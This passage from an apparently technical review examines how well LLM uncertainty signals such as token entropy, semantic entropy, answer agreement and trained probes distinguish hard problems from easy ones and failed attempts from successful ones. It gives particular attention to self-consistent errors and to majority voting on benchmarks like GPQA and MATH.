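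The sorting version predicts this pattern at the difficult end, but the signal is weak even there. The group rated most difficult contains only 36% of the never-solved combinations. The models rated the rest as easier and placed 80 of them in the easiest group. The ratings also don't separate extreme successes from anything else, since accuracy is the same in the two easiest groups.

Because the analysis groups problems by rating instead of by pass rate, it can't show how accurate the signal is within each pass-rate band. It also combines 38 models that may use the scale differently. If one model rates a routine problem 3 and another rates it 6, the pooled correlation will be weaker than the correlation within either model. The models gave their ratings in separate conversations, so the ratings provide no evidence about the outcome version.

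The irrelevant passages made the problems harder for the models, but the models' difficulty ratings and the agreement between their runs barely reflected this. The passages lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems slightly easier, by 0.18 points on average (p = 0.07). When Akimitsu requested explanations, the passages lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, but a consistency score, which is 1 when all five answers match, only fell from 0.878 to 0.869.

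Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can't fall on a problem that a model never solves. The relationship between rating and loss is roughly half as strong when problems that a model solved less than half the time are left out.

### Signals that do not rise steadily with difficulty

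To sort easy tasks from hard ones, a signal must differ reliably between the two extremes. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared several candidate signals on 1,000 competition mathematics problems. They measured difficulty by the share of other models that failed each problem, so their results describe difficulty across a population of models, not a single model's pass rate.

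Semantic entropy had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with this difficulty, and token entropy only about 0.25. Bao and colleagues also had the model answer seven rewordings of each problem and counted how often pairs of answers disagreed. This disagreement rate and the length of the solution each correlated with difficulty about as strongly as semantic entropy did. Among problems the model answered correctly, the correlation was 0.44 for semantic entropy and 0.14 for token entropy. A model's answers therefore vary more on problems that are hard for other models, even when it gets those problems right.

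*Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) found a similar trend in 40 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems labelled by difficulty. In four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, the number of distinct answers rose with labelled difficulty and was higher when the model was wrong.

Token entropy can instead follow a U shape as difficulty increases. *DiffAdapt* (2025) found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on DeepMath-103K, another set of mathematics problems. Entropy was low on normal problems and high on both hard and easy ones, even though the model solved most of the easy ones. The paper attributes the high entropy on easy problems to overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning longer than the problem needs.

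A U shape contradicts the sorting version for token entropy, because successes on the easiest problems and failures on the hardest would both have high entropy. A system that flagged high-entropy responses for checking would flag many of the easiest problems along with the hardest. In Zhou and colleagues' data, however, questions with lower entropy tended to have higher pass rates. This may be because AIME and GPQA contain few very easy questions, so they may cover only the part of the curve where entropy rises with difficulty. Either way, the sorting version seems better supported for disagreement between answers than for token entropy.

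### Predicting attempts at the same question

Only comparisons between attempts at the same task can provide evidence for the outcome version. Zhou and colleagues don't report within-task AUROC by pass-rate band, but two averages in the table of results by model allow an indirect test. One weights all questions equally, while the other weights each question by its number of success–failure pairs and so depends mostly on questions with intermediate pass rates.

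For the logit gap, the equal-weight average is 0.615 and the pair-weighted average is 0.583. Both combine the same AUROCs, so the AUROC must tend to be lower on questions with a more even split of successes and failures. This gives some support to the outcome version, and the pair-weighted average is lower for all five models. But the difference is tiny for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, and it reverses for both when entropy is the measure. The difference also has no confidence interval, and AUROCs from questions with only a few failures or successes are very noisy. The averages also don't show whether certainty works better on questions that are nearly always solved, nearly never solved, or both.

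Easy and hard tasks may need opposite rules for predicting success from uncertainty. *ARES* (2025), which proposes a training method for models that reason about images and text, compared correct and incorrect responses at different difficulty levels. On easy problems, correct responses were shorter and had far fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones. On hard problems, correct responses were typically longer and had more high-entropy tokens, which the paper attributes to the exploration needed to find a solution.

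If this reversal also holds among attempts at a single task, a rule that predicts success from low entropy would have an AUROC above 0.5 on easy tasks and below 0.5 on hard ones, and would be uninformative somewhere in between. The signal would be most informative at the extremes, consistent with the outcome version, but using it would require already knowing whether the task was easy or hard. Averaging over all tasks would hide this pattern because the two effects would partly cancel.

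*ARES* groups problems by difficulty, so some of the contrast could still come from differences between problems in the same group. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates uncertainty from a model's outputs alone, uses a check that would help here. It keeps every response's score fixed, randomly reassigns the right and wrong labels among the responses to each question, and recalculates AUROC many times. Each question keeps its number of correct answers, so any above-chance AUROC that remains after shuffling comes from differences between questions. The scores are informative about individual responses only to the extent that the original AUROC is higher than the shuffled ones.

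The check matters most on extreme tasks because, as *Pinocchio* points out, a predictor that ignores the responses can still look accurate on questions that almost every model fails. Applying the same shuffling separately to extreme and intermediate tasks would be a simple test of the outcome version. Zhou and colleagues collected enough data to do this for mathematics and science, since even a question with a 5% failure rate has about 26 failures in 512 attempts.

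### Easy and hard benchmarks

Some studies that seem to contradict the claim vary the difficulty of whole benchmarks. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 sets of questions in eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and language. They labelled each set "standard" or "hard". The standard sets came from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language-model tests, and the hard ones from benchmarks that current models struggle with. Six of the models had accuracies between 27% and 52% on the hard questions.

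After answering, each model rated its confidence, effort, ability, understanding and three more emotional qualities on a scale from 1 to 10. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the hard sets, the best single rating had a higher AUROC than confidence, by an average of 6.7 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. The researchers then used regression to model how AUROC varied with question type and difficulty label, letting average AUROC differ between models.

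Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated the analysis with five ways of classifying the questions, such as by type of knowledge or by whether the question called for fast or deliberate thinking. Difficulty had no significant effect in any of the five, but failures were easier to predict on questions that required recalling facts than on questions that required several steps of reasoning. When they analysed only the reasoning sets, difficulty did have a significant effect, and failures were easier to predict on the easier sets.

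Neither finding settles either version of the claim, because a benchmark's accuracy is an average. A benchmark with 50% accuracy could consist of questions that a model always solves and questions that it never solves, or entirely of questions that it solves half the time. A perfect measure of difficulty would have an AUROC of 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. "Standard" and "hard" benchmarks can both contain any mixture of extreme and intermediate tasks, so finding no difference between them doesn't rule out a large difference between pass-rate bands. The better results on easier reasoning sets could come from a wider spread of pass rates or from more informative ratings. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question could separate these explanations, but the AUROCs use only one answer per question.

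The same applies to *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which measured how well 33 models' confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) in six subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Within a model, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across areas was 0.01. But the AUROCs for individual areas were unreliable. When the researchers split the questions randomly in half, the pattern of AUROCs across the six areas in one half had a median correlation of only 0.157 with the pattern in the other. That much noise would make a real relationship hard to see. The paper also notes that in areas with high accuracy, AUROC depends on very few errors.

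Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) encountered that problem in *How Language Models Fail*. They trained classifiers to predict failure from the token probabilities in a single response to each question, using nine models and benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. They say their method needs moderate failure rates, and they excluded combinations of model and benchmark with a failure rate outside 15–60% if the classifier's AUROC was also below 0.55. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, failed only 1.1% of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With only about 15 failures, an uninformative signal could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65 by chance.

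At the other end, Thoria and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA-Diamond, where it failed 63.4% of the questions and the classifier's AUROC was 0.40, which is worse than chance. There were about 126 failures and 72 successes, so a shortage of examples can't explain the low AUROC. Because the classifier's poor performance was part of the reason for exclusion, we can't tell from the combinations they kept how well token probabilities predict failure on benchmarks that a model mostly fails.

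These exclusions don't conflict with the evidence for the sorting version, because a benchmark where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails has few of the easy comparisons between the two extremes.

### Early signs of difficulty and late signs of error

Information about the question and information about the attempt appear in different parts of a response. Zhou and colleagues calculated the logit gap over the beginning and the end of each response separately:

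| Part of the response | Between-task ranking | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |

After 1,000 tokens, certainty ranks questions almost as well as it ever will, but it cannot predict which attempts at a question will fail. Even the first 100 tokens give a between-task ranking score of 0.578. Zhou and colleagues use this early information to decide how many responses to generate for each question.

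Evidence about whether a particular attempt succeeds comes mostly near the end of the response. Uncertainty over the last 5% of a response had a within-task AUROC of 0.651, the highest of any window tested. Removing the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens made almost no difference, so the signal isn't just the certainty of the answer's tokens. Using only the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole response raised AUROC most for entropy and the top token's log probability, by 0.057 each. For Gemma 4-26B, however, the logit gap had a lower AUROC at the end than over the whole response.

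This timing suggests another explanation for Thoria and colleagues' main result. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark, some split by difficulty, they found that the opening part of a response predicted failure better than the whole response did. They call this "committed failure" and interpret it as the model settling early on a wrong line of reasoning. In the other nine, the whole response generally predicted failure at least as well as the opening, which they interpret as uncertainty that persists to the end.

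Using only the opening increased the area under the precision–recall curve by a small amount, 0.013 on average. This area measures how many warnings are correct as a system catches more of the failures. The gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best opening length for each combination after seeing the results. All 14 combinations in the "committed" group had a positive gain, but this is not independent evidence for the theory, because the researchers assigned combinations to that group partly on the basis of a positive gain.

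More importantly, Thoria and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on one response per question. An opening full of uncertain tokens could mean that the model has made a mistake or only that the question is hard. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, whose only overlap with this study was GPT-OSS-20B, the opening contained information about the question's difficulty but none about the particular attempt. Sampling many responses to each question would show whether the early signal that Thoria and colleagues found can distinguish failed attempts from successful ones on the same question.

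## Knowledge and science questions, and errors the model repeats

If a question has only one right answer, a model that gets it right 95% of the time gives the same answer at least 95% of the time. A model that gets it wrong 95% of the time may give a different wrong answer on every attempt, or the same wrong answer on nearly all of them. Signals based on how much the answers vary can distinguish successes from scattered errors, but not from repeated ones. The sorting version of the claim therefore fails on some of the questions a model does worst on.

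### Why low answer entropy can mean either extreme

| Answers over many attempts | Pass rate | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% correct, 5% on one wrong answer | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| 95% on one wrong answer, 5% correct | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| Twenty different answers at 5% each, one of them correct | 5% | 4.32 bits |

Entropy depends only on the shares of the answers, so exchanging the right answer and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. For a question with pass rate p,

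answer entropy = outcome entropy + (1 − p) × entropy of the wrong answers

With nineteen possible wrong answers, the entropy among the wrong answers can be anything from 0 to log₂ 19, or 4.25 bits. At a pass rate of 95%, wrong answers are rare enough to add at most 0.21 bits, so answer entropy is between 0.29 and 0.50 bits. At a pass rate of 5%, it can be anywhere from 0.29 to 4.32 bits. Answer entropy therefore detects failure only when the model gives many different wrong answers instead of repeating the same one.

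A question that the model solves half the time has an answer entropy of at least 1 bit. A monitor that rechecks every answer with entropy above 0.9 bits would recheck all such questions, but it would accept the repeated error in the second row, where the model is wrong on 95% of attempts.

### Errors that survive fifteen more attempts

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, named the most extreme cases "self-consistent errors". They used questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each question, they took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the original answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing.

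For each model, they built one test set in which every error was self-consistent and another in which none was, with equal numbers of errors and of correct answers in each. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 |

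Across four models and both datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low figures are almost inevitable given how self-consistent errors are defined. When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is at its minimum, so the error can at best tie with a correct answer, and it has lower entropy than any correct answer whose samples varied. The drop for P(True) and the probe is more informative, because neither measures agreement between samples.

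Tan and colleagues scored one answer per question, so all of these comparisons are between different questions. A question with no successes in 15 samples could still have a pass rate as high as 20%, the upper end of the Wilson interval, so some of these questions may not be extreme failures. The count also depends on temperature. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more errors with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

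### How many errors repeat

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They altered each question rather than resampling the same prompt, making three variants for each of up to ten kinds of change, such as paraphrasing, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. Their consistency score measures agreement between the answers to the original question and its variants, and is 1 if all the answers match. The error rates below are calculated from their counts.

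| Consistency | Share of observations | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 90% | 5.8% | 60% |
| Below 0.8 | 10% | 34% | 40% |

Here the odds of an error are about eight times higher when consistency is below the threshold. But the models were consistent so often that most errors still fall above the threshold. Accepting only consistent answers lowers the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold hardly helps, because in 78% of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants.

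Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement among a model's answers was a much less reliable sign of correctness on GPQA-Diamond. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with each person collecting 50 answers per question in each setting. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the GPQA results for the full GPT-4.1, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every person who tested it, even though they had written their own prompts.

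The two studies' results are compatible once the models' accuracy is taken into account. The finance models answered more than 90% of questions correctly, so a consistent answer was probably right even if consistency did little to predict correctness. GPT-4.1 answered only about half of the GPQA questions correctly, but its agreement was still high on most of them.

### Scale, post-training and reasoning

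Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors, but the reduction was in errors that varied between samples. On SciQ, self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as frequent as model size increased, or became slightly more frequent. Answer entropy therefore could not detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

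Another possible cause is post-training, which turns a base model, trained only to continue text, into an assistant. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose token probabilities had a geometric mean of at least 0.95. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and each post-trained model gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

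The exact factor is unreliable because the base models made so few of these errors. For Qwen3-8B, the count rises from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison but from 92 to 924 in another. The chat format accounts for part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, the factor fell to between 4 and 14.

They also drew ten more answers to each question on which a model had made a near-certain error, and 68% of the errors from post-trained models recurred. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. The drop is not always this large. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy with Qwen3-8B and an ERNIE model on TriviaQA and a set of Chinese factual questions.

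Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, which tested Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Post-training improved both calibration and AUROC for token probabilities and for two forms of expressed confidence. Huang and colleagues used open questions, many about obscure entities, while the Qwen3 models chose from listed options after brief reasoning.

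*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge questions eight times in each mode. The main measure was the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same question are identical. If six attempts fail, four with answer X and two with answer Y, this probability is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47.

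This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the 32-billion-parameter model. With reasoning, the model errs on fewer and harder questions, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on only the questions where both modes produced at least two errors. The effect held in all nine combinations that had enough of these questions.

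Reasoning also reduced the share of GPQA questions on which fewer than half of the attempts were correct, from 47% to 34% for the smaller model and from 39% to 27% for the larger one. Agreement between attempts distinguished correct from incorrect answers about equally well with and without reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Reasoning thus makes errors rarer, but the remaining errors are harder to recognise from disagreement between attempts.

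### What guessing does to multiple-choice results

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random has a pass rate of 25%. It fails all four of four attempts 32% of the time, so a question can look like an extreme failure by chance. A true pass rate near zero means that the model systematically picks wrong options. Questions on which the model can only guess are therefore intermediate tasks on such a benchmark, and only those it systematically gets wrong are extreme failures.

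When a model doesn't know the answer to an open question, it tends to give many different wrong answers, so its pass rate is near zero and its answer entropy is high. On a question with four options, entropy can't exceed 2 bits, which it reaches when the model guesses uniformly and has a pass rate of 25%. At a pass rate of 5%, entropy is at most 1.79 bits, and it can fall to 0.29 if the model always gives the same wrong answer when it fails. High answer entropy on GPQA, which has four options per question, is therefore a sign of an intermediate pass rate more than of one near zero. This also applies to the GPQA questions in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

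Guesses also agree with each other by chance. Ding notes that with four options, the share of the most common answer can't fall much below a quarter. Random guessing gives a higher share in small samples, averaging 44% with eight guesses. A score of 0.44 would suggest some real preference on an open question, but with eight samples and four options, pure guessing produces the same score on average.

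Lucky guesses limit how well any signal can rank answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. The limit on AUROC for a score fixed by task, given earlier, then simplifies to

highest AUROC = 1/2 + K/(2a)

Althoubi derives the same ceiling in a different way, by assuming that a signal can rank known answers above errors but can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. On an open question, the chance c of guessing correctly is close to 0, so the share K of answers the model knows equals its accuracy a, and the ceiling is 1. On GPQA, Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386, which makes K equal to 0.18. More than half of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and the ceiling would be 0.735. Agreement's actual AUROC of 0.605 looks less poor against that ceiling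 than against 1.

Models don't guess uniformly, and a preference for one option letter can look like confidence. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Part of the agreement among answers had come from choosing the same position.

### Questions on which voting makes things worse

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, runs a model several times on the same question and keeps the most common answer. It helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model picks the right option on 30% of attempts and one particular wrong option on 45%. A single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, but a vote over many attempts almost never does. If the shares are swapped, voting raises the success rate from 45% to nearly 100%.

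In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often each case occurs on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, using 64 answers per question from two small models without a reasoning mode. Voting had a lower success rate than a single attempt on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

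Both can be true because losses are smaller than gains. Voting can lower a question's success rate by at most its single-attempt rate, which must be below 50% if a wrong answer wins the vote. The largest losses were 47 and 46 percentage points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70. Bahuguna also counted losses of any size, so the majority that voting harmed includes any question whose success rate fell from 2% to zero.

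High agreement didn't reliably identify the questions on which the vote was right:

| Share of the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B: vote correct | Llama-3-8B: vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
| 50–75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75–100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

Qwen's most consistent answers were its most accurate, but almost half of them were wrong. Llama's accuracy hardly changed with agreement. Bahuguna considers this unexplained, but there may be little to explain, because Llama's accuracy on single attempts was barely above the guessing rate. The group with the highest agreement also had only 35 questions, so Llama's true accuracy there could be anywhere from 16% to 45%.

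Bahuguna also directly tested the outcome version by drawing another 64 answers per question from Qwen. The test measured the margin at the token that names the chosen option, which is the log probability of that letter minus that of the next best letter. Across all questions, the margin exceeded 10 (odds of about 22,000 to one) for 82% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones. When Bahuguna compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 2.2. The margin helped slightly in predicting which questions the model would fail, but it gave no detectable help in predicting which attempts would fail.

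Even answers that contradicted the majority usually had margins equivalent to odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna interprets this as a sign that the written reasoning already determines the option before the model outputs the letter. Averaging token entropy over the whole response doesn't help, because the answer is one token among about 600 and the average mostly reflects how predictable the wording is.

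Giving more weight to confident answers does not improve the vote either. Althoubi tried seven weighting schemes on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Does uncertainty work better for knowledge than for reasoning?

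Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, reported that token entropy predicts errors on questions that test knowledge but barely predicts them on questions that need reasoning. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. They measured entropy over the tokens of the models' answers, which were only a token or two long.

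| AUROC of answer-token entropy | Phi-4 | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| All subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The often-quoted AUROCs of 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in mathematics are for Phi-4 alone. Entropy predicted the largest Qwen model's errors in mathematics as well as it predicted Phi-4's in biology. Law depends heavily on knowledge but had some of the lowest AUROCs, which doesn't fit the explanation that entropy works better on knowledge questions. When Sychev and colleagues had another model label each question by whether it needed complex reasoning, the AUROC gap between the two groups was only 0.03 for Phi-4 and Qwen 72B, and at most 0.07 for any model.

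Two months later, Tao and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark. Across 80 models, uncertainty estimates were more reliable on subjects that need reasoning than on those that need knowledge. Some of the disagreement comes from how the subjects are labelled, because Tao and colleagues count biology as a reasoning subject and law as a knowledge subject. Both studies find better results in biology than in law, but their results for mathematics conflict.

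A likely reason is that the models in the larger study reasoned briefly before answering. A model that must choose an option immediately can't work through a calculation and may be guessing on much of the mathematics, which would limit the AUROC of any signal. Tao and colleagues also used different signals: the average token probability of the whole response, the model's confidence stated as a number, and the amount of hedging in the text as rated by a second model. Hedging worked best overall. For small models, though, it worked partly because the second model gave high uncertainty ratings to responses that ignored the instructions, and those responses were often wrong.

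More recent results cast doubt on a general rule about subjects. In Althoubi's 2026 experiments, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks for a single model. Answer entropy was much steadier, with every model averaging an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 across the five benchmarks. Those averages include open mathematics questions, where wrong answers can vary more than on GPQA.

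### Attempts to detect confident errors

If a model repeats an error with high probability, detecting it requires information other than the model's answers. Several methods use the model's internal values. Semantic energy, a measure from Ma and colleagues, uses raw logits instead of probabilities. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12 and 5 for two candidate tokens give the same probabilities as logits of 7 and 0. Semantic energy treats the higher logits as a sign of greater confidence, on the theory that a model produces them for material it has seen often in training.

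When all samples for a question had the same meaning, semantic entropy was zero, so its AUROC on these questions was 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 for semantic energy. Improvement is most needed on these questions, because in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Over all questions, semantic energy raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. It requires access to logits, which many commercial providers don't offer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) instead combines token probabilities from all the samples with semantic entropy, but reports that consistent, confident errors remain difficult to identify.

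Filtering answers by the entropy of the model's final layer removes few of its near-certain errors. Huang and colleagues looked at what each layer of Mistral-7B would predict if it were the last. For right and wrong answers alike, the prediction stayed spread out through most of the network and then narrowed abruptly in the last 15% of the layers. The final layers were expected to look similar because the researchers had selected only answers that ended with high probability, but the earlier layers didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. In a test on Llama 3 8B, an entropy threshold that kept 97% of the correct answers removed about 5% of the near-certain errors. Discarding 3% of all answers at random would have removed 3% of those errors. The best of five methods that need no retraining, which contrasts the predictions of different layers, removed 8%.

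Trained probes have produced far larger gains, most strikingly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on four models:

| Signal | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.51–0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55–0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.44–0.64 |
| Trained probe | 0.80–0.94 |

The dataset, not the model, supplies both right and wrong answers to each question, and the probe uses the model's activations as the model processes each answer. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't explain the probe's success. This design puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, since it normally has one value per question. It is unclear how well the probe would work on answers that a model writes itself.

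The advantage is specific to misconceptions. On three more ordinary datasets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about the same as a probe (a simple classifier that uses the model's activations). Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred poorly, with an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for post-trained models, so a probe needs labelled answers from varied sources to be reliable on new questions.

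A second model can help when its errors are different. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's activations and combined it with the original probe. The AUROC on self-consistent errors rose by 0.01 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, even adding a 3-billion-parameter model helped a little. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the best combination used only the larger model's activations. The method is then closer to having a more capable model judge the answer than to measuring the original model's uncertainty.

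How often two models share errors seems to vary widely. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the finance questions, Zhang and colleagues found 159 consistent errors shared by GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, about 3.5 times the number expected if the models failed independently. Some of that excess is unsurprising, because hard questions cause both models to fail even if they share no misconception, but it still makes each model less useful for checking the other.

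The remaining option is to change the training. Preference training rewards a model for making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, and the standard method always rewards a wider gap. Huang and colleagues limited the gap, and set the limit lower where the original model was less certain. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 35% fewer near-certain errors with the limit than with the standard method (1,559 compared with 2,409). But most of that difference comes from errors that prolonged standard training adds. After one pass, the limit reduced near-certain errors by only 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591.

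## Mathematics problems

Most mathematics benchmarks require a number or an expression instead of a choice among listed options, so lucky guesses are rare and wrong answers can vary between attempts. This makes sorting problems by pass rate easier than on GPQA. Predicting which attempts at the same problem will fail is still hard, though somewhat easier for problems the model usually solves.

### Why scattered wrong answers help

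*Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* collected 40 solutions to each MATH problem and found that the number of distinct answers rose with the labelled difficulty. This helps answer entropy predict success, because entropy rises as the wrong answers spread out, and the spread affects entropy more when the pass rate is low. The worked values below compare a model that always divides its errors equally between two wrong answers with one that divides them among two, then four, then sixteen as problems get harder.

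| Pass rate | Entropy with two wrong answers throughout | Entropy with two, four, then sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.57 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 50% | 1.50 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 10% | 1.37 bits | 4.07 bits |

If the scatter of wrong answers stays constant, a problem solved a tenth of the time has slightly lower answer entropy than one solved half the time, so ranking by entropy puts them in the wrong order. If the scatter grows with difficulty, entropy rises steadily. Scatter also helps majority voting. In the last row, the right answer has a share of only 10% but is still the most common, because each of the sixteen wrong answers has 5.6%.

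A count of distinct answers exaggerates the trend, because 36 wrong solutions have room for more different answers than four do. Althoubi's measure, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match, avoids this. Lower values mean more scatter. These are the results for the two Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and on two sets of competition problems:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
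|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

With reasoning off, two wrong answers matched about a third as often on AIME as on the easier MATH-500. Errors on harder problems therefore seem more varied as well as more common, although the benchmarks' different answer formats could explain part of the gap.

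As on GPQA, reasoning reduces the scatter of answers. On MATH-500, the smaller model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without it. With reasoning, only 25 of the 500 problems had two or more errors in eight attempts, compared with 117 without it. The 0.59 for AMC is based on only seven problems, those with at least two errors in both modes. Even with reasoning, wrong answers matched far less often on AIME than on GPQA, where the probability of a match was about 0.75. Answer entropy should therefore detect failures better on hard competition problems than on hard multiple-choice science questions.

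### Answer entropy and token entropy

Bao and colleagues used 1,000 competition problems, half from E2H-AMC, which has difficulty ratings based on students' results, and half from HARP. The table shows the rank correlation between each signal and a problem's difficulty for other models, separately for problems that the model under study answered correctly and those it got wrong.

| Signal | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, correct only | HARP, correct only | Both sets, wrong only |
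|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Disagreement between rewordings | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Solution length | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The comparison somewhat favours answer entropy, which uses seven answers per problem, while token entropy uses one. The comparison also covers different numbers of models, four for answer entropy and eight for token entropy. But solution length also comes from a single response and tracks difficulty about as well as answer entropy does, so one response contains a good deal of information about difficulty that its average token entropy does not capture.

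A correlation of 0.51 is better than it sounds. Bao and colleagues split their eight reference models into two groups of four in every possible way and compared the difficulty rankings from the two groups. The median correlation was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. On HARP, then, one model's answer entropy predicted the results of other models about as well as four models' results predicted those of another four. (It had a slight advantage, since the average over seven models is a steadier target than the average over four.)

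Among problems that the model got wrong, answer entropy tracked difficulty no better than token entropy did. This may be partly because these problems are mostly hard, so their difficulty varies less. Repeated errors would also weaken the relationship between answer entropy and difficulty, because answer entropy is low when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a hard problem.

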